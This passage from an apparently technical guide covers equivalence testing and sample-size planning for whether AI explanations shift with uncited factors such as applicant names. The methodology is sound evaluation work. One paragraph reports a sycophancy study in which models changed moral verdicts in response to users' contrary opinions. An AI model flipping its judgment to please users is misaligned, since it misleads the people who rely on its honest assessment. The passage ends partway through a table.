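If explanations cite a reason about half the time, a film website with a ten-point margin needs about 430 explanations for each version to have a good chance of showing equivalence. The lender, with its two-point margin, needs about 10,700 for each version. A study with far fewer will probably be inconclusive even if the explanations are perfectly stable.

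### Power to show equivalence

The power of an equivalence test is the probability of concluding equivalence when the true effect has a specified negligible size, whereas the power of an ordinary test is the probability of a significant result when the true effect has a specified nonzero size.

As the true effect grows, an ordinary test gains power because large effects are easier to detect, while an equivalence test loses power. The equivalence test's power is highest when the true effect is zero, and its chance of passing drops to 5% at the margin, where passing becomes an error. Even with a small sample, an ordinary test at the 5% level has at least a 5% chance of a significant result, but TOST cannot pass if the sample is so small that 1.645 standard errors exceed the margin.

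Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, study whether two ways of training a model perform equally well. Their power formula applies to any estimate that is roughly normally distributed:

$$\text{Power}(\Delta) = \Phi\left(\frac{m-\Delta}{SE} - 1.645\right) + \Phi\left(\frac{m+\Delta}{SE} - 1.645\right) - 1$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The first and second terms are the probabilities of passing the tests against the upper and lower margins, respectively. If the formula gives a negative number, the power is zero.

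### The sample size for independent responses

Suppose the true effect is zero and the citation rate is *c* in both versions. With *n* independent explanations of each version, the standard error is √(2*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*). TOST passes if the observed difference is no further from zero than *m* − 1.645 *SE*. For a power of 1 − β, the observed difference must stay within that limit with probability 1 − β, which requires

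$$m - z_{1-\alpha}\,SE = z_{1-\beta/2}\,SE$$

where *z*<sub>q</sub> is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *q*. Substituting the standard error and solving for *n* gives

$$n = \frac{2c(1-c)\,(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta/2})^2}{m^2}$$

The formula halves β because the observed difference can be either too high or too low to show equivalence. At 80% power, the researcher accepts a 20% chance of failing to show equivalence, 10% in each direction. The two *z* values are then 1.645 and 1.282, so the standard error has to be about a third of the margin.

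The table gives the number of explanations needed per version for a 5% risk of false equivalence and 80% power.

| Citation rate | Margin of 10 points | 5 points | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 429 | 1,713 | 10,705 |
| 62% or 38% | 404 | 1,615 | 10,089 |
| 70% or 30% | 360 | 1,439 | 8,993 |
| 85% or 15% | 219 | 874 | 5,460 |

Halving the margin quadruples the required sample, and raising the power to 90% increases it by about 26%. By the same kind of approximation, detecting a ten-point difference with 80% power at a citation rate of 85% takes about 201 explanations per version. Showing equivalence therefore requires slightly more explanations than detecting a difference, as Lakens also notes.

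If explanations never cite a factor, the exact calculation used earlier for gender applies instead, and 29 responses per version are enough to rule out a ten-point change.

These figures explain why the traits row failed in the nurse experiment, where 85% of the original explanations cited traits. With 100 responses per version and that citation rate, the standard error is about 5 points, so TOST at a ten-point margin passes only if the observed difference is below 1.7 points. When the true effect is zero, that happens only 26% of the time, and with fewer than 69 responses per version the test could never pass. As noted earlier, the experiment had no chance of showing equivalence for age.

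Forgetting to halve β is an easy mistake. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates how many test questions are needed to show that a compressed model is as accurate as the original. The calculation assumes a true difference of zero, so it should use the *z* value for β/2 (1.282), but it uses the one for β (0.842). Its sample sizes therefore give about 60% power, not the stated 80%. For MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Singh's figure of 2,164 questions at a two-point margin should be about 3,000. With β halved, detecting a difference as large as the margin takes slightly fewer questions than showing equivalence, not more, as Singh writes.

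### The cost of assuming no effect at all

The table assumes that changing the uncited factor has no effect, which is the most favourable case but rarely realistic. If the true effect is negligible but not zero, the observed difference tends to fall closer to one margin. The next table shows the consequences for a citation rate of 85% and a margin of ten percentage points, with the standard error calculated as if both versions had that rate.

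| True effect | Power with 219 per version | Needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 80% | 219 |
| 1 point | 78% | 227 |
| 3 points | 64% | 324 |
| 5 points | 43% | 631 |
| 7 points | 22% | 1,752 |

A true effect of five points nearly triples the required sample. If the rate falls from 85% to 80%, the variance also rises, and the required sample becomes 711. Liu and Chow published a similar table for drug trials in 1992. For a moderately variable drug and a margin of 20%, a trial needs 20 subjects if the products are identical, 24 if they differ by 5%, 52 at 10% and 200 at 15%.

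When the true effect is a sizeable fraction of the margin, the observed difference is very unlikely to reach the opposite margin. Almost the whole of β then belongs to one side, and the sample size is approximately

$$n = \frac{2c(1-c)\,(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{(m-|\Delta|)^2}$$

This version gives the 631 in the table, but it is wrong for very small effects. At a true effect of one point it gives 195, fewer than the 219 needed for an effect of zero, which is impossible. Shen, Russek-Cohen and Slud (2014), in *Exact calculation of power and sample size in bioequivalence studies*, found this flaw in a widely used pair of formulas for drug trials. In one of their examples, a trial with 50 subjects has a power of 72% rather than the supposed 80%. They derive the exact power as an integral that a computer can easily evaluate. Their results agree closely with the power curves that Phillips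 published for TOST in 1990 without an explicit formula. For effects close to zero, one can also try different values of *n* in the power formula until the power reaches 80%.

The researcher still has to choose a true effect to plan for. The effect of placebo edits is a sensible guess, because changing an uncited factor will probably move the explanations at least as much as rewording does. If placebos typically shift the citation rate by three points, planning for an effect of zero would be optimistic.

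### More items or more explanations per item

The sample sizes above are for a single item. In a study of many items, the standard error also has to reflect how much the effect of the edit differs from item to item. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effect across items. With *K* items and *R* explanations of each version of each item,

$$SE^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{2c(1-c)}{KR}$$

Drawing more explanations per item shrinks only the second term. Suppose the citation rate is about 85% on every item, the effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across items, and the researcher can draw at most 1,000 explanations per version.

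| Items | Explanations per version of each item | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.5 |

With a five-point margin and a true average effect of zero, the power to show equivalence is about 85% with 1,000 items, 69% with 100, and almost zero with 10.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) splits the variance of benchmark scores in the same way. In one example, the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Taking two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and taking four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. In another example, which compares two models on 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the study can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. For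 an equivalence test, the smallest margin that gives 80% power would fall from 13.9 points to 7.9.

Items are often more expensive than explanations, because someone has to write each edit and check it. Using the same assumptions as in the table above, these designs all give 80% power at a five-point margin:

| Explanations per version of each item | Items | Total per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 908 | 908 |
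| 5 | 209 | 1,045 |
| 10 | 122 | 1,220 |
| 25 | 70 | 1,750 |
| 100 | 43 | 4,300 |

Going from one explanation to ten saves nearly 800 items and costs only about 300 extra explanations per version. Going from 25 to 100 saves 27 items and costs 2,550. No amount of sampling brings the requirement below 35 items. If preparing an item costs *C* times as much as generating and scoring one explanation of each version, the cheapest design uses

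$$R = \sqrt{\frac{C \cdot 2c(1-c)}{\tau^2}}$$

For *C* = 20, this comes to about 23 explanations.

Items that share a template or source text provide less information than the same number of independent items. Miller reports that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error of a model's score. Bringing the standard error back down to the unadjusted figure would take about nine times as many passages. A researcher who inserts 50 job titles into one hiring template should likewise base the sample size on the number of templates.

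Miller also advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise. At temperature zero, a model that would cite a reason 60% of the time may cite it every time, and one that would cite it 40% of the time may never cite it. A small shift across 50% can look like a complete reversal. The noise between repeated explanations disappears, but the variation between items may grow. Temperature zero makes sense if users will receive explanations generated that way.

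### Claims about one item

Repeated sampling of a single item is the right design when the claim is about that item. An applicant who disputes a rejection wants to know whether her name affected the reasons in her own letter, and she can't learn that from other applicants' letters. The relevant population is then all the explanations the model might give for her application, so τ drops out of the formula. The nurse experiment has this design, so 100 more responses to the same question would make its estimate more precise.

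The same applies to a fixed set of items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that someone interested in only a specific set of questions needs to measure only the randomness of the model's responses. In the ten-item study above, the standard error for the average effect is 1.6 points for those ten items, compared with 3.5 points for items in general. A company that uses ten fixed prompts could reasonably report the first figure, but it could not claim that its model's explanations are stable for other prompts.

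### Pairing

Each item should appear in both its original and its changed version, because comparing an item with itself removes differences between items. For example, explanations may cite experience often for senior jobs and rarely for junior ones. Such differences would add noise if the originals came from one set of jobs and the changed versions from another.

With one explanation per version, the sample size depends on *q*, the share of items whose score changes:

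$$K = \frac{q\,(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta/2})^2}{m^2}$$

In the earlier paired example, 28 of 200 items gained or lost a reason, so *q* was 14%. At a ten-point margin, the formula gives 120 items. Two separate sets of items with the same citation rate would need about 410 items each.

Pairing reduces the number of items needed by more when citation rates vary more between items. If every item had a citation rate of 85%, two explanations would disagree 25.5% of the time by chance, and pairing would not reduce the number at all. If 85% of items always produced the reason and the rest never did, no pair would disagree by chance. For compressed models, Singh estimates that pairing reduces the number of questions by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7, depending on the benchmark. (Using the wrong *z* value does not affect these ratios.) Singh also found that a benchmark's difficulty does not predict its *q*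 well. Scores changed on 14% of questions in a typical MMLU comparison but on only 5% for GPQA, a harder science test, so MMLU requires nearly three times as many questions. Researchers studying explanations have no comparable records, so they will usually have to measure *q* in a pilot study.

### Planning from a pilot

A pilot should supply the variances for the calculation, not the expected effect, because an effect estimated from a few items is too noisy to plan around. If the pilot uses the same number of explanations per item as the main study, the planning formula needs only *s*<sub>d</sub>, the standard deviation of the differences between items:

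$$K = \frac{s_d^2\,(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta/2})^2}{m^2}$$

A ten-point margin requires 42 items if the standard deviation is 22 points, as it was in the earlier study of 40 items with 25 explanations of each version.

To plan for a different number of explanations, the researcher first has to separate the two sources of variation. For each item in the pilot, with observed rates *ĉ* and *ĉ′*, the variance due to sampling is approximately

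$$\frac{\hat c(1-\hat c) + \hat c'(1-\hat c')}{R-1}$$

Subtracting the average of this quantity from *s*<sub>d</sub><sup>2</sup> gives an estimate of τ<sup>2</sup>. If the rates in the 40-item study were near 60% and 65% on every item, τ would be about 17 points. Collecting 100 explanations per version instead of 25 would reduce the required number of items only from 42 to 30.

Small pilots give unreliable estimates of the variance. Knopov and Shvai describe a comparison of two training methods, with two runs each, that had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence at its margin. They estimate that 12 runs per method would have given 80% power, but because this estimate is based on only four runs, its approximate 95% interval is 4 to 3,542 runs. In their experiments, planning with the point estimate of the variance often led to a study that was too small, which suggests using an upper confidence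 bound instead. For a pilot with 20 items and roughly normal differences, the 80% upper bound is 1.39 times the estimated variance, which would raise the required number of items from 42 to 58.

Formulas become awkward when the design includes an imperfect scorer, rare reasons or several templates. Simulation handles all of these:

1. Draw the planned number of items at random, with replacement, from a model of items based on the pilot.
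2. Give each item a true citation rate in both versions, with the chosen average effect and the estimated variation between items.
3. Generate the planned number of explanation scores from these rates, including the scorer's errors.
4. Run the exact test that the plan specifies and record whether it passes.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times. The share of passes is the power.

The model in the first step should not treat the pilot's observed rates as true rates. An item that produced the reason in five out of five explanations may have a true rate of 80%. Using the observed rates would add new sampling noise to the noise already in the pilot, which would exaggerate the variation between items.

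The researcher should rerun the simulation with the true effect set at each margin. The test should then pass no more than about 5% of the time, and a higher rate means the test is unsound. Knopov and Shvai ran this check in 108 settings with 2,000 repetitions each. The highest rate was 6.3%, which is about what chance would produce across that many settings.

A study that requires several uncited factors to pass together needs more power for each one.

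### Power calculated from the observed effect

After a non-significant result, some researchers calculate observed power, which is the power their study would have had if the true effect equalled the observed one. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) lists 19 journals that had published articles recommending power calculations after an experiment, and shows that observed power adds no information beyond the p-value.

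In the nurse experiment, the ordinary test for the citation of age gave a p-value of 0.13. Any two-sided test of this kind with that p-value has an observed power of 33%, whatever the sample size. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, so a non-significant result always has observed power below about 50%. Nobody can therefore use high observed power to argue that a non-significant result supports stability.

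The same is true of TOST. Treating the observed difference as the true effect turns the power formula into

$$\Phi(z_L - 1.645) + \Phi(-z_U - 1.645) - 1$$

which depends only on the two test statistics that the researcher already has. For the citation of traits, it gives 21%.

Calculating the power to detect some larger effect, as in the power approach, doesn't help either. In an example from Hoenig and Heisey, the observed mean is 2 and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. A true mean of 4 is compatible with the data because it lies inside the interval. Yet the power approach would seem to rule it out, because the test had a 97% chance of detecting a true mean of 4 and found no significant effect.

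Some power calculations made after a study avoid this defect. The 26% figure for traits in the nurse experiment uses the observed citation rate but assumes a true effect of zero instead of the observed two points. It shows that 100 responses were too few and helps in planning the next study. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) objects to the blanket suspicion of such calculations, and the University of Texas's *COMMON MISTEAKS* accepts that some can help in planning a future study.

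### Stopping as soon as the test passes

Running TOST after every batch of responses and stopping when it passes raises the risk of false equivalence, because each extra test is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the true effect and the margin are both exactly ten points, and the researcher tests after 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 responses per version. The risk of declaring equivalence at some point is then about 13% instead of 5%. With no limit on the number of tests, one would eventually pass. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) explains that the guarantee on ordinary p-values holds at a fixed sample size but not at an arbitrary stopping time.

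One remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and apply a stricter threshold at each. For five equally spaced looks, a method that Stuart Pocock developed for clinical trials raises the critical value from 1.645 to about 2.12. At a citation rate of 85% and a ten-point margin, a researcher might plan for up to 300 responses per version and test after every 60. If the true effect is zero, the study has about 80% power and at least a 40% chance of stopping by 180 responses per version, while a design with a single test would always need 219 for the same power.

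Another approach, which uses e-values, lets the researcher check the results as often as they like. E-values are non-negative statistics whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The researcher multiplies the e-values of successive observations and rejects the null hypothesis if the product reaches 20. When the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that such tests are formally equivalent to adaptive trial designs, which let researchers change later stages of a study in response to earlier ones.

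To rule out a gender citation rate of 10% or more in the nurse experiment, the researcher can divide the probability of each response at a 1% rate by its probability at a 10% rate, and multiply these ratios together. A response that does not cite gender multiplies the product by 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, and one that does multiplies it by 0.01/0.10 = 0.1. If no response cites gender, the product passes 20 after 32 responses, only three more than the fixed-sample test needs. If one response cites gender, the product needs 56 non-citing responses to pass 20. The researcher runs this calculation separately for the original and the changed version. Once both products reach 20, the researcher can rule out a change of ten points or more in either direction.

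When explanations cite a factor more often, the researcher can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results. The researcher declares equivalence once the whole interval lies within the margins. *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (2022) constructs confidence sequences for comparing two groups, and *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) applies e-values to equivalence tests. Confidence sequences give wider intervals than ordinary methods at any given sample size, so plain TOST usually needs fewer responses if the researcher can fix the sample size in advance.

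Stopping early because equivalence looks very unlikely does not require a stricter significance threshold, since it cannot produce a false finding of equivalence, but it does reduce power. If the study is meant to cover items in general, each new batch should consist of new items, because more explanations of the same items would not reduce the uncertainty caused by variation between items.

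## Changes that cancel out in the average

Suppose a company receives 100 job applications, half for warehouse work and half for nursing. When the applicant's first name is Emily, a model cites experience in 50% of its explanations for each application. Changing the name to James raises the rate to 70% for the warehouse applications and lowers it to 30% for the nursing ones, so the average effect is zero. With 25 explanations of each version of every application, the standard error is about 2.4 points, and TOST on the mean passes at a ten-point margin about 99% of the time, even though the name changes the rate by 20 points for every application.

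The test has correctly shown that there is no large net shift. That may be enough for an employer who only wants to know how many letters mention experience. It does not show that the name has no effect on any application. (Variation between items also lowers the power of the test, but in this example not by enough to stop it passing.)

In *Causal quartets*, Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023) draw four patterns of individual effects that have the same average. The effect can be constant, vary a little, vary so much that it is positive for some people and negative for others, or be zero for most people and large for a few. A drug study usually cannot distinguish these patterns because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. Language models are easier to study in this respect because a researcher can give the model both versions of an item as often as needed.

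The last pattern is also common in practice. Huang and Zhang (2026) measured how often a user's contrary opinion changes a model's verdict on 240 short moral scenarios in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. The average effect for Anthropic's Sonnet 5 was 25.5 points, but it was 91.7 points on the ten scenarios where the model's own answers had been most divided.

Sometimes the study design causes the cancellation. If half the original applicants are women, an edit that swaps genders turns women into men in half the items and men into women in the rest. A model that cites experience 20 percentage points more often for men will then show an average effect of zero. The researcher can prevent this by always subtracting the rate for women from the rate for men, whichever version was the original. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, do the equivalent in a regression by coding the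 two directions of an edit as +1 and −1. If the researcher expects the direction of the effect to depend on the type of job, they can also run TOST separately for each type and require equivalence in each. Neither precaution prevents cancellation from a pattern the researcher didn't anticipate.

### Why counting changed explanations does not work

An alternative is to count how often the stated reason differs between the two versions, so that increases and decreases both add to the count. However, stated reasons also differ between runs on the same input. *LIFT* (2025) uses a fine-tuned language model to explain the risks of truck driving, and at a temperature of 1.0 its ranking of some risk factors was unstable across runs on identical input. Asking for an explanation can add to the variation. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), several models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, interpreted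 the word "possible" much less consistently when they also had to explain their answers.

In the job example, one explanation of each version could be compared, with a disagreement recorded when only one of them cites experience. If the original's explanations cite experience 50% of the time and the edited version's 70%, the two disagree 50% of the time. Two explanations of the original also disagree 50% of the time, so the disagreement rate is the same whether the edit has a 20-point effect or none. Subtracting the disagreement within the original doesn't solve the problem. If the edit raised the rate of citing experience from 60% to 80%, explanations would disagree 44% of the time between versions and 48% within the original, giving an estimated effect of −4 points.

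Research on models' answers faces the same problem. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) defines the flip rate as the raw disagreement between answers to two versions of a prompt. This is reasonable for its main comparison of models, which uses a temperature of zero, but at higher temperatures the rate would include sampling noise. Huang and Zhang compare each conversation with a copy that omits only the user's pushback. In one condition, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 changed its answer 26% of the time without any pushback. They subtract the rate without pushback from the rate with it, which is sound because both rates count departures from the same fixed answer.

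Yang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of 919 medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. The paraphrase is a placebo edit, so the 14.1% reflects both sensitivity to wording and any sampling noise. Measuring sampling noise alone requires running the unchanged prompt repeatedly, as they did for another medical benchmark.

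### A corrected distance

The solution is to subtract the disagreement within both versions. Sort each explanation into one of several categories according to its main reason. Let *p*<sub>k</sub> be the probability that an explanation of the original gives reason *k*, and *q*<sub>k</sub> the same probability for the changed version. Two independent explanations of the original give the same reason with probability Σ*p*<sub>k</sub><sup>2</sup>, and one explanation of each version gives the same reason with probability Σ*p*<sub>k</sub>*q*<sub>k</sub>. The disagreement between versions (*B*) and within each version (*W* and *W′*) is therefore

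$$B = 1 - \sum_k p_k q_k \qquad W = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2 \qquad W' = 1 - \sum_k q_k^2$$

Twice the first minus the other two gives

$$D = 2B - W - W' = \sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2 - 2\sum_k p_k q_k = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

This distance is zero only if every reason is equally likely in both versions. For a warehouse application, with the two categories "cites experience" and "does not", it is 2 × 0.50 − 0.50 − 0.42 = 0.08. The nursing applications also give 0.08, so the average over all 100 applications is 0.08. With two categories, *D* is twice the squared change in the citation rate, so it is never negative and the values for different applications cannot cancel out. The typical change is √(*D*/2), here 20 percentage points.

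For a yes-or-no score, half the average distance equals Δ² + τ², where Δ is the average effect and τ² is the variance of the effect between items. TOST on the mean bounds only Δ. In the example, Δ is zero and τ is 20 points.

Estimating *W* and *W′* requires at least two explanations of each version of every item. The researcher counts how many pairs of explanations disagree, and must not pair an explanation with itself. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives a similar unbiased estimate that leaves out self-pairs.

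A simpler approach computes the observed share of each reason in both versions and adds up the squared differences. This is the same as including the self-pairs, which always agree, so it understates the disagreement within each version and makes the distance too large. With *R* explanations per version, the excess is (*W* + *W′*)/*R* on average. At a citation rate of 50% and ten explanations, an edit with no effect would appear to have a distance of 0.10, or a typical change of 22 points. Adding items does not reduce this bias. The corrected estimate doesn't have this bias, but it will be negative for some items, and replacing those values with zero would bring part of the bias back.

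A similar bias probably affects the effect sizes in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025). Rauba and colleagues told nine models to "act as" one of eight characters and measured how far the responses to a medical question shifted. None of the 72 effect sizes is below 0.12, although most are not significant. The researchers also compare the similarity between versions only with the similarity within the original. If two explanations counted simply as the same or different, this measure would miss the change from 50% to 70% entirely. They use a graded measure of similarity in meaning, however, so the two similarities are unlikely to match so exactly.

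### Testing whether the distance is negligible

A distance cannot be negative, so one upper bound replaces the two tests of TOST. If a typical change of ten points is the smallest that matters, the margin is 2 × 0.10² = 0.02, and the null hypothesis is that the average distance is at least 0.02. The researcher computes the corrected distance for each item, then resamples the items with the bootstrap. The upper bound is the 95th percentile of the resampled averages, and the test passes if this bound is below 0.02. Also resampling the explanations within each item would inflate the distance, because it would create duplicates that always agree.

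In the job example, the estimated distance would be about 0.08 with an upper bound of about 0.10, so the test clearly fails. The data rule out typical changes above 22 points, but not changes of 10 or 20 points.

The test needs far more data when there are few explanations per item. The table assumes a citation rate of 50%, no effect on any item, a margin of 0.02 and 80% power, and uses a normal approximation.

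| Explanations per version of each item | Items | Total per version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11,593 | 23,186 |
| 5 | 1,392 | 6,960 |
| 10 | 327 | 3,270 |
| 25 | 51 | 1,275 |

The most efficient way to measure the average effect is to sample one explanation for each of many items. To test for changes that cancel out in the average, it is better to sample each item repeatedly, because doubling the number of explanations per item cuts the number of items needed to about a quarter.

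Using the smallest number of items in the table is risky, however, if large effects are rare. Suppose the edit changes the citation rate by 71 points on 2% of items and has no effect on the others. The average distance is then just above the margin, so the test should pass no more than 5% of the time. But a sample of 51 items has a 36% chance of including no affected items, in which case the test would usually pass. It takes about 150 items to bring the chance of missing them all below 5%.

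Even a correct result does not rule out effects on individual items. The average distance can be below 0.02 even if almost a quarter of the items change by 20 points, or almost 4% change by 50 points, as long as the others do not change.

The distance also gives little weight to changes spread over many reasons. If five reasons each become four points more common and five others each become four points less common, 20 explanations in 100 have moved to a different reason, but *D* is only 0.016. Using a few broad categories reduces this problem. When explanations cite several factors, the researcher can instead score each factor separately as yes or no.

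An imperfect scorer shrinks the distance more than it shrinks the average effect. If its errors shrink a ten-point change to eight points, they multiply the distance by 0.8² = 0.64, so the margin has to fall from 0.02 to about 0.013.

### Tests of whether two distributions are identical

Other tests compare whole distributions instead of averages, but most have the wrong null hypothesis for this purpose. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) checked whether companies that offer access to Meta's Llama models were running the published versions. They sampled text from each service and from the published model, and tested the null hypothesis that the two distributions were identical. The test flagged 11 of 31 services.

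Gao and colleagues' test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which depends on a chosen measure of similarity, called a kernel. They use the squared MMD, which is the average similarity within one sample, plus the average within the other, minus twice the average between them. If the similarity is 1 for two explanations with the same reason and 0 otherwise, the squared MMD equals *D*. With a graded similarity, the same formula works for free text. They mostly use a kernel that counts matching characters or tokens at the same position. This kernel detects altered models well, but one extra word at the start of an explanation would shift everything after it, so a kernel that measures similarity of meaning would be better for comparing stated reasons.

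A service can pass the test while running an altered model. In simulations with an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect various alterations, but it was much less likely to detect a model that stored its numbers at half the usual precision. With very large samples, the test would also flag trivial differences.

Rauba and colleagues also test for identical distributions. They state that a non-significant result means only "no detectable semantic shift" under the chosen similarity measure, and does not show that the distributions are identical. Yet they describe large models as stable in medical roles because none of those roles had a significant effect. For GPT-4, the medical practitioner role had a non-significant effect of 0.25, close to the significant effect of 0.28 for the conference reviewer role. In Yang and colleagues' reanalysis, only 5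 of 120 tests showed that an edit to a patient's gender or writing style changed the output significantly more than a harmless edit did, but the other 115 do not show that any additional effect was small.

Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, reverse the usual null hypothesis and take the MMD between the two distributions to be at least as large as the margin. One of their two versions of the test assumes that the estimated squared MMD is roughly normally distributed. This assumption fails when the true distance is close to zero, so with a small margin the test declares equivalence too often, as it did when they compared images of handwritten 1s with a mixture of 1s and 3s.

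The other version of the test adds an allowance for sampling error to the observed distance, and declares equivalence only if the sum is below the margin. The allowance is the 95th percentile, estimated by resampling, of the combined distances between each sample and the distribution it came from. This controlled the rate of false equivalence findings in Liu and Gandy's experiments, but it reduced power. For a single item with a citation rate of 50% and a ten-point margin, the test would need about 620 explanations per version of the item for 80% power, compared with 429 for TOST. It is therefore most useful for a single item whose explanations the researcher wants to compare as text or across many reasons. With many items, resampling the items is simpler and also accounts for differences between them.

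Liu and Gandy suggest setting the margin at the smallest distance for which the test has a chosen power. That margin widens as the sample shrinks, so it has the same defect as a margin of two standard errors. Setting the margin relative to the cited factor's effect avoids this. For example, if changing an applicant's years of experience gives a distance of 0.72, the typical change is 60 points. A margin of 0.02 then requires the name's typical effect to be less than 10 points, a sixth of the effect of experience.

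## Testing many uncited factors

A job application may contain a dozen facts that the model's explanation never cites, such as the applicant's name, home town, hobbies and marital status. Selective dependence concerns all of them, so a researcher usually has to run many equivalence tests. Whether these need a correction depends on what the researcher wants to claim afterwards:

- "None of these ten factors matters" is a joint claim, which is true only if every effect is negligible. Each equivalence test can run at the usual 5% level.
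- "The name and the home town don't matter" picks out factors that passed. The equivalence tests then need a correction.
- "The applicant's age does matter" reports the result of a search. It rests on tests for a difference, so those are the tests to correct.

### Claiming that none of the factors matters

Suppose that one of ten factors, the applicant's age, shifts the explanations by more than the margin. The joint claim is then false, but the researcher will make it only if all ten tests pass. The test for age passes at most 5% of the time, and requiring the other nine to pass as well cannot raise the risk of a false claim. The same intersection-union argument justifies running each of TOST's two one-sided tests at 5%.

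Berger proved the general result for quality control in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980). One of his examples is upholstery fabric, which must meet nine standards, including a minimum breaking strength, a limit on shrinkage and a flammability test. If the buyer tests each property at the 5% level and accepts only fabric that passes every test, the risk of accepting substandard fabric is at most 5%. The proof does not require the tests to be independent, which is useful because a realistic joint model of nine such measurements would be very hard to build, as would a joint model for ten edits to a job application.

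The risk is greatest when the fabric narrowly fails one standard and easily meets the others. Berger shows that this risk can reach the full 5% when the standards are one-sided, such as a minimum strength. With equivalence tests, the risk stays below 5% because each test has both an upper and a lower limit, so even a factor with no effect sometimes fails its test. For example, if age has an effect exactly at the margin and the other nine factors have none, and each of those nine tests is independent of the rest and has 80% power, the risk of a false joint claim is about 0.7%.

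Choi and colleagues reported that each of the 12 models in their analysis was as accurate in Korean as in English, to within ten points, on puzzles that differed only in language. Because this is a joint claim, it needs no correction for the number of models. They would have needed a correction if some models had failed and they had named only those that passed.

A researcher therefore can't fix a failed joint claim by dropping the factor that failed. If nine of ten factors pass at the 5% level, the intersection-union argument no longer applies to the claim "none of these nine factors matters", because the researcher chose the nine using the test results.

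### The cost in power

The joint claim is hard to establish because a single failure defeats it. At a citation rate of 85% and a ten-point margin, 219 explanations of each version give one test 80% power if the factor has no effect. Ten independent tests with that power all pass only 0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 11% of the time. For an 80% chance that all ten pass, each test needs a power of

$$0.8^{1/10} \approx 97.8\%$$

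This raises the sample from 219 to about 395 explanations per version. Small effects raise it much further. If each factor shifts the citation rate by three points, 219 explanations give each test 64% power, and all ten tests pass about 1% of the time. An 80% chance that all ten pass would then require about 700 explanations per version.

The alternative test that Brown and colleagues constructed has almost no advantage over TOST at such high power.

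These figures assume that each factor has its own batch of original explanations. Usually, all ten changed versions are compared with the same batch, which makes the estimated effects correlated. If every version has the same number of explanations, the correlation between any two effects is about 0.5, so the tests tend to pass or fail together. With 219 explanations per version, the chance that all ten tests pass rises from 11% to about 24%. Reaching an 80% chance requires about 365 explanations per version instead of 395. Sharing also means that only one batch of original explanations is needed instead of ten.

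### Naming the factors that passed

If several factors do matter, each can pass by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of four effects exactly at the margin passes an uncorrected test is about 19%, and with ten effects it is about 40%. Statisticians call this chance the familywise error rate.

The simplest way to keep the familywise error rate at 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Lauzon and Caffo (2008), in *A Novel and Simple Rule of Thumb for Multiplicity Control*, note that it applies to equivalence tests without modification. With ten factors, each test runs at 0.5%, so the 99% confidence interval, rather than the 90% interval, has to lie within the margins. The sample needed for 80% power on each factor rises from 219 to about 380 explanations per version.

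The table compares this with the sample needed for a joint claim, again assuming a citation rate of 85%, a ten-point margin and no true effects. The joint column also assumes independent tests.

| Factors | Explanations per version for an 80% chance that all pass, uncorrected | Explanations per version for an 80% chance for each factor, with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 219 | 219 |
| 5 | 343 | 332 |
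| 10 | 395 | 380 |
| 20 | 447 | 427 |
| 50 | 514 | 488 |

Going from ten factors to 50 adds only about 30% to the sample per version, but the total grows much faster because every factor needs its own changed version. When the changed versions share an original, it is more efficient to sample the original more heavily, since it enters every comparison. The best ratio of original explanations to explanations of each changed version is roughly the square root of the number of factors. With ten factors, 790 explanations of the original and 250 of each changed version give the same precision as 380 of each, and the total falls from 4,180 to 3,290.

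Holm's method is a step-by-step version of Bonferroni that never passes fewer factors and often passes more. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on. The first factor whose p-value is above its threshold fails, and so do all the factors after it. This limits the chance of passing any factor that matters to 5%. Suppose that three of the ten factors matter. When the researcher reaches the first of these, at least three factors remain, including that one, so the threshold is at most 0.05/3. The chance that any of the three has a p-value that low is at most 5%.

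The next table applies this to ten invented TOST p-values. Its last column gives the thresholds for controlling the false discovery rate, a more lenient standard.

| Factor changed | TOST p-value | Holm threshold | False discovery rate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
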